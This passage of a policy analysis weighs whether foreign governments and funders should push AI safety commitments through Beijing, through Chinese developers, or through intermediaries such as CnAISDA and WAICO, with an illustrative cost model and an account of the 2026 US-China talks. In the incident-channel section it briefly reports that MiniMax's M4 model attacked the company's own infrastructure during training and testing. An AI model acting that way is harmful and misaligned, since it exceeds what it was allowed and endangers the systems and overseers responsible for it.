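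Some American officials object to the whole direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A proposal that Graylin heard in Shanghai partly addresses his concern. Each country would keep its own laws, and the two would agree only on common terms, reporting forms and tests. The proposal is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries.

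A more basic problem is that the United States lacks both a team to carry out such a technical arrangement and a political coalition to sustain it, and Graylin has no answer to this.

### The case for the firms

Developers know things about their models that no ministry knows. Paul Triolo, also writing for Asia Society, explains that a thorough evaluation can require saved versions of a model from different stages of training, data on its internal activity, and the computing systems that run it. Teams that build large models have experience with all of these. Officials can order a test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, but they need the company's cooperation to run it well.

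Some companies also act before the state requires it, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking data from its model's training. An outsider could help such a company go further without waiting for a new regulation. The British and South Korean governments took this approach when they invited individual companies to sign the Seoul commitments.

Companies may also want things that foreigners can supply. Several developers told Graylin that Washington would give them more computing power if it really cared about safety, because labs short of computing power test less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving, since the same chips could train a more dangerous model. But an outsider could lend them time on its own computers for safety tests only.

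Access to foreign markets is another possible inducement. Central and local governments in China want shares in AI start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. These companies sometimes value their foreign reputation more than state money, so foreign offers can compete with official ones.

The main objection to approaching companies is that most of them treat safety as a matter of compliance. Graylin had this impression in July, before Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax took their most visible precautions. These precautions weaken the objection for those four developers, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the industry.

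A company that signs alone also risks falling behind its competitors. An agreement could reduce this risk by taking effect only after, say, four of the five largest developers have joined. Beijing's power to forbid companies from joining is harder to get around. The government let Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI sign the Seoul commitments, but all three were start-ups, and they signed before China tightened its control of AI exports.

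### The case for CAICT and CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues recommend a less direct approach, in which foreigners worry less about formal structures and more about helping Chinese institutions adopt shared technical concerns for their own reasons. One of their examples is the AIIA's 2024 pledge, a domestic version of the Seoul commitments.

Their main example is CnAISDA. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite considerable controversy. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, and some of China's leading AI experts increasingly wanted one too. By late 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role. The government finally backed a network that included many of the existing institutions. The invitation had helped create a Chinese safety organization without requiring foreign funding.

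But the result was modest. In June 2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. Singer and colleagues reply that foreigners still benefit from a clear point of contact.

Other intermediaries have more technical skill but limited authority. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most capable evaluator of advanced models in China. But there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's unreleased model, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. It also develops models, so it would be testing its competitors. CAICT is more closely tied to the state, but it can't stop a release on its own either.

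American restrictions are another obstacle. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist that limits foreign organizations' access to American goods and technology. Other governments have more freedom. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has worked with the academy on red-teaming and that Britain's institute has contacted Chinese organizations.

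Intermediaries are therefore most useful for developing tests and adapting foreign ideas. They can tell outsiders which proposals Chinese officials might accept, but an outsider who wants a company to delay a dangerous release must still persuade the company or the state.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice between addressing Beijing and addressing the firms depends on. Suppose an outsider wants five companies to join a safety agreement, and each needs 4 more units of benefit to do so. Direct offers to all five must provide 20 units in total, and they succeed with probability *v*, the chance that Beijing allows the companies to join.

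An offer to Beijing costs *B* and brings in all five companies with probability *p*. The outsider pays in either case, whether or not the offer succeeds. On average, each success costs 20/*v* through the companies and *B*/*p* through Beijing. Beijing is the better target when

*B*/*p* < 20/*v*, or *B* < 20*p*/*v*.

If *v* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.2, an approach to the companies that costs 20 works out to an average of 40 per success. A deal with Beijing costs less per success if its price is below 20 × 0.2/0.5, or 8. An outsider could therefore be wise to refuse a deal with Beijing for 10 even while spending 20 on the companies.

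| Assumption | Beijing is cheaper if *B* is below |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 |
| The outsider pays only if its offer succeeds | 20 |
| There is a 10% chance that Beijing would bring in all five anyway | 5 |
| There is a 20% chance that Beijing would bring in all five anyway | 0 |
| Half the companies that Beijing brings in comply only on paper | 4 |
| Half the companies that the outsider pays directly comply only on paper | 16 |

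In the third row, the chance of success without any offer is 10 percent. An offer to Beijing raises it by 10 points to 20 percent, while direct offers raise it by 40 points to 50 percent. The limit is therefore 20 × 0.1/0.4, or 5. If the chance without any offer were already 20 percent, an offer to Beijing would add nothing and wouldn't be worth making.

The risk that firms will comply only on paper can be a reason to address either Beijing or the firms. Firms might do the minimum when officials order them to join, because they never wanted the agreement. They might also do the minimum if a foreign funder pays them, because the funder can't inspect their work. Beijing could inspect it, if it cared enough.

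The formula compares the average cost of a success, which makes sense for an outsider that can try repeatedly. For an outsider with only one chance, the probability of success matters more. If an agreement is worth 100 to the outsider, direct offers have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30. An offer to Beijing at a price of 8 has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 8, or 12, and even a free one would be worth only 20.

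The model also treats the five companies as a group, although an outsider could start with one company for 4 units. However, part of those 4 units may compensate the company for delays that its competitors avoid. If Beijing bound all five, each would need less compensation, and Beijing might accept less.

Nobody knows the values of *v* and *p*. The three Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments show that Beijing sometimes allows companies to join, but no foreign offer has yet persuaded it to bring in the whole industry. The events of 2026 give a better idea of what Beijing would want in return.

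### What Beijing wants and what Washington has offered

The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against listings they considered unjustified. Huawei was not part of the request because it had accepted that its status was permanent.

Chinese contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Other proposals were joint investment in AI infrastructure and mutual restraint in business competition, with Beijing pressing its companies to compete less aggressively abroad. Tariffs had become a lesser concern.

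Yet Washington has mostly offered tariff relief. At the September summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to more favorable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China also agreed to buy American coal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The talks there covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions. Days later, Washington added Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba, according to a headline in Caixin.

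These deals were part of a broad trade relationship and were not made in exchange for AI safety measures. Neither government has said that a tariff cut depended on anything a developer did. Washington has therefore not tested whether Beijing would impose a safety requirement in return for the removal of companies from the lists.

Graylin suggests testing this with a conditional pilot that removes a few less sensitive companies. Washington could reverse the removals if the other side failed to do its part. The pilot would also make the choice between Beijing and the companies less important, since Beijing wants the removals and the companies would benefit directly. Skeptics reply that it would give Chinese companies real technological capability in return for goodwill. Washington could partly answer this objection by requiring something it can check, such as a published test result for every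 new model.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The American government has mainly addressed Beijing. At the May summit in Beijing, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to America's lead in AI.

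China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry also decides whether Chinese developers may export their technology, so the talks could in principle link foreign safety concerns to permission for overseas releases, though there is no public sign that they have.

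Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government still wrote "AI" in its official statement, which is otherwise almost identical to the American one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

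A bigger problem is that the White House did not define an incident. MiniMax's M4, for example, attacked the company's own infrastructure during training and testing. Officials might disagree about whether such an attack is a serious warning to share with the other country or a contained test that did no outside harm. Without a definition, a developer can't know which events to report to its government, although MiniMax disclosed this one publicly.

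The two sides also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) reported that in October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, so an outsider that decides to address Beijing still has to find the right office.

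The November agenda dealt more directly with developers' work. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the governments expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri wanted them to take up this subject. But exchanging methods does not oblige any company to use them, and neither government appears to have published the results of a November round.

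Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Even a detailed agreement would apply to the armed forces and would not set rules for when DeepSeek or Moonshot should withhold a model.

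### Xi's warning about loss of control

Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 is the best evidence that Beijing might act without foreign inducement. In the speech, his first keynote at the annual conference, he warned that humans could lose control of AI. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes in DigiChina's forum that he also called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response systems. She expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

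If Schaefer is right, a foreigner who offers Beijing something in return for a testing rule may be rewarding it for what it already plans to do. The party leadership was also interested in these measures before the 2026 talks. According to Singer and colleagues, a Politburo meeting in April 2025 called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. However, Xi was still asking for much the same systems 15 months later, so a foreign offer might speed them up.

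In an article for DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the change in tone differently from Bessent. Lu writes that Chinese leaders saw the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while their companies lagged behind. As Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they are worried too. If Lu is right, Beijing should become more interested in guardrails as it catches up, not less as Bessent's account implies, and foreigners could expect it to ask for less in return.

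The timing fits Lu's explanation somewhat better, because Xi gave the speech when Chinese models were already close to the American ones. But both explanations could be true, since a government that is slightly behind might fear its own models as well as its rival's.

Experts disagree about how much the speech will change. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, while Graylin, who attended the same conference, found that regulators still focused on content. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that possible limits on open models might reflect concern about technology leaking abroad more than about AI itself.

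October's draft export rules contain no safety test for developers, which supports Arcesati's caution. TC260's September framework goes further on loss of control, but it is voluntary.

Companies may still have responded to the speech. Samm Sacks of New America said in DigiChina's forum that officials at the conference gave general guidance that companies would interpret and might benefit from following. Z.ai delayed the release of its model weights about a month later, but the hacking ability it had just measured was a more immediate reason.

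### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. China has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centers for Southeast Asia and Africa.

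WAICO gives foreign governments a new way to reach Beijing, but so far it has dealt with subjects other than frontier safety. None of its programs requires a Chinese developer to test or withhold a model. Beijing is also the one offering inducements, in the form of training and easier technology exports to governments that join.

Graylin describes two interpretations of WAICO. In the first, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO complements the UN, whose secretary-general wants a global fund for similar training and computing projects. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about WAICO's work. Graylin recommends that Western governments take part as observers or help develop evaluation standards. Schaefer won't be convinced that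 WAICO is gaining real traction until a wider range of countries joins.

Existing members may have more influence over the companies than Western observers would. Brazil and Indonesia are large markets, and Chinese developers depend on foreign demand for growth. If several members refused to use a model in public services unless its developer published safety results, companies would have a commercial reason to do so. Beijing would also find it awkward to object to a request from countries it had just recruited.

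Another possibility is an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several people in Shanghai raised this idea with Graylin unprompted, and Graylin considers it the most concrete opening for cooperation among many countries. Such a standard would suit governments that don't want to join a Chinese-led organization.

### Zhipu's blacklisting

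In January 2025, eight months after Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, saying that its AI research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu disputed this. American companies now generally need a license to sell technology to it.

Washington's stated reason for listing Zhipu was military, and nothing suggests that it listed the company for signing the commitments. A company can test its models carefully while helping an army. But signing did not protect Zhipu from being listed. Britain and South Korea had organized the commitments, and neither could promise how the United States would treat a company that joined.

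Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that foreign safety promises bring little reward. Even so, according to Singer and colleagues, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025, only weeks after the listing. They may have wanted international recognition, or thought that signing was too small a burden to matter.

The listing probably does more harm to larger offers. In the illustrative model, a company that expects to lose half of any benefit to a later sanction must be promised 8 units to get the 4 it wants. The direct offers would then total 40 units. Dealing with Beijing wouldn't avoid this problem, because people in Shanghai told Graylin that they doubted the United States would honor its agreements.

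Removing Z.ai from the list in return for published risk thresholds and outside testing would be a striking way to rebuild trust, but it would be difficult to justify in Washington because better safety tests would not address the military complaint. The offer may also lose value over time. According to Triolo, Z.ai has already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, so it depends less on American technology than before.

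### Whether a government agreement has changed a firm's conduct

There is no public evidence that an agreement between Beijing and another government has led a Chinese developer to run a new test, delay a model or disclose a danger. The 2026 talks have produced no published duties for companies. The 2023 Bletchley summit contributed to the creation of CnAISDA but is not known to have led to changes at any company.

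The Seoul commitments had a clearer, though indirect, effect. They inspired the AIIA pledge, and after CAICT followed up on it, several companies reported on their safety work. Foreign governments had influenced what Chinese companies disclosed, mainly through an institute they did not control.

Outsiders may also have influenced Moonshot without any agreement. The company filtered hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which addressed a weakness that American government evaluators had reported in the previous model. Moonshot did not cite their test as the reason.

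A foreign laboratory can test an open-weight model without permission from Beijing or the developer, and the developer's customers can read the results. Publishing such tests is therefore a cheap first step for a foundation or a small government. But the tests come too late to prevent the model's release, and they can't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

To influence a model before its release, outsiders need the company's cooperation and at least Beijing's tolerance. They could ask Beijing for less than a rule that binds the whole industry. Suppose that in the illustrative model, an offer to Beijing costing *C* only raises the chance that it allows companies to join from 0.5 to 0.8. The outsider then pays 20 + *C* in total, or an average of (20 + *C*)/0.8 per success. This is cheaper than approaching only the companies if *C* is below 12. A better chance of permission could therefore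 be worth more to the outsider than the 8 units it should pay for a one-in-five chance of an order to all five companies.

A government could use the existing dialogue to ask Beijing to state that developers may share safety test results with foreign evaluators without breaking China's rules on technology exports or state secrets. Foundations and companies can't offer tariff cuts, but they could then pay for tests like the one DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. Beijing would have less reason to refuse if the evaluators worked in China and the model's weights stayed on the developer's servers.
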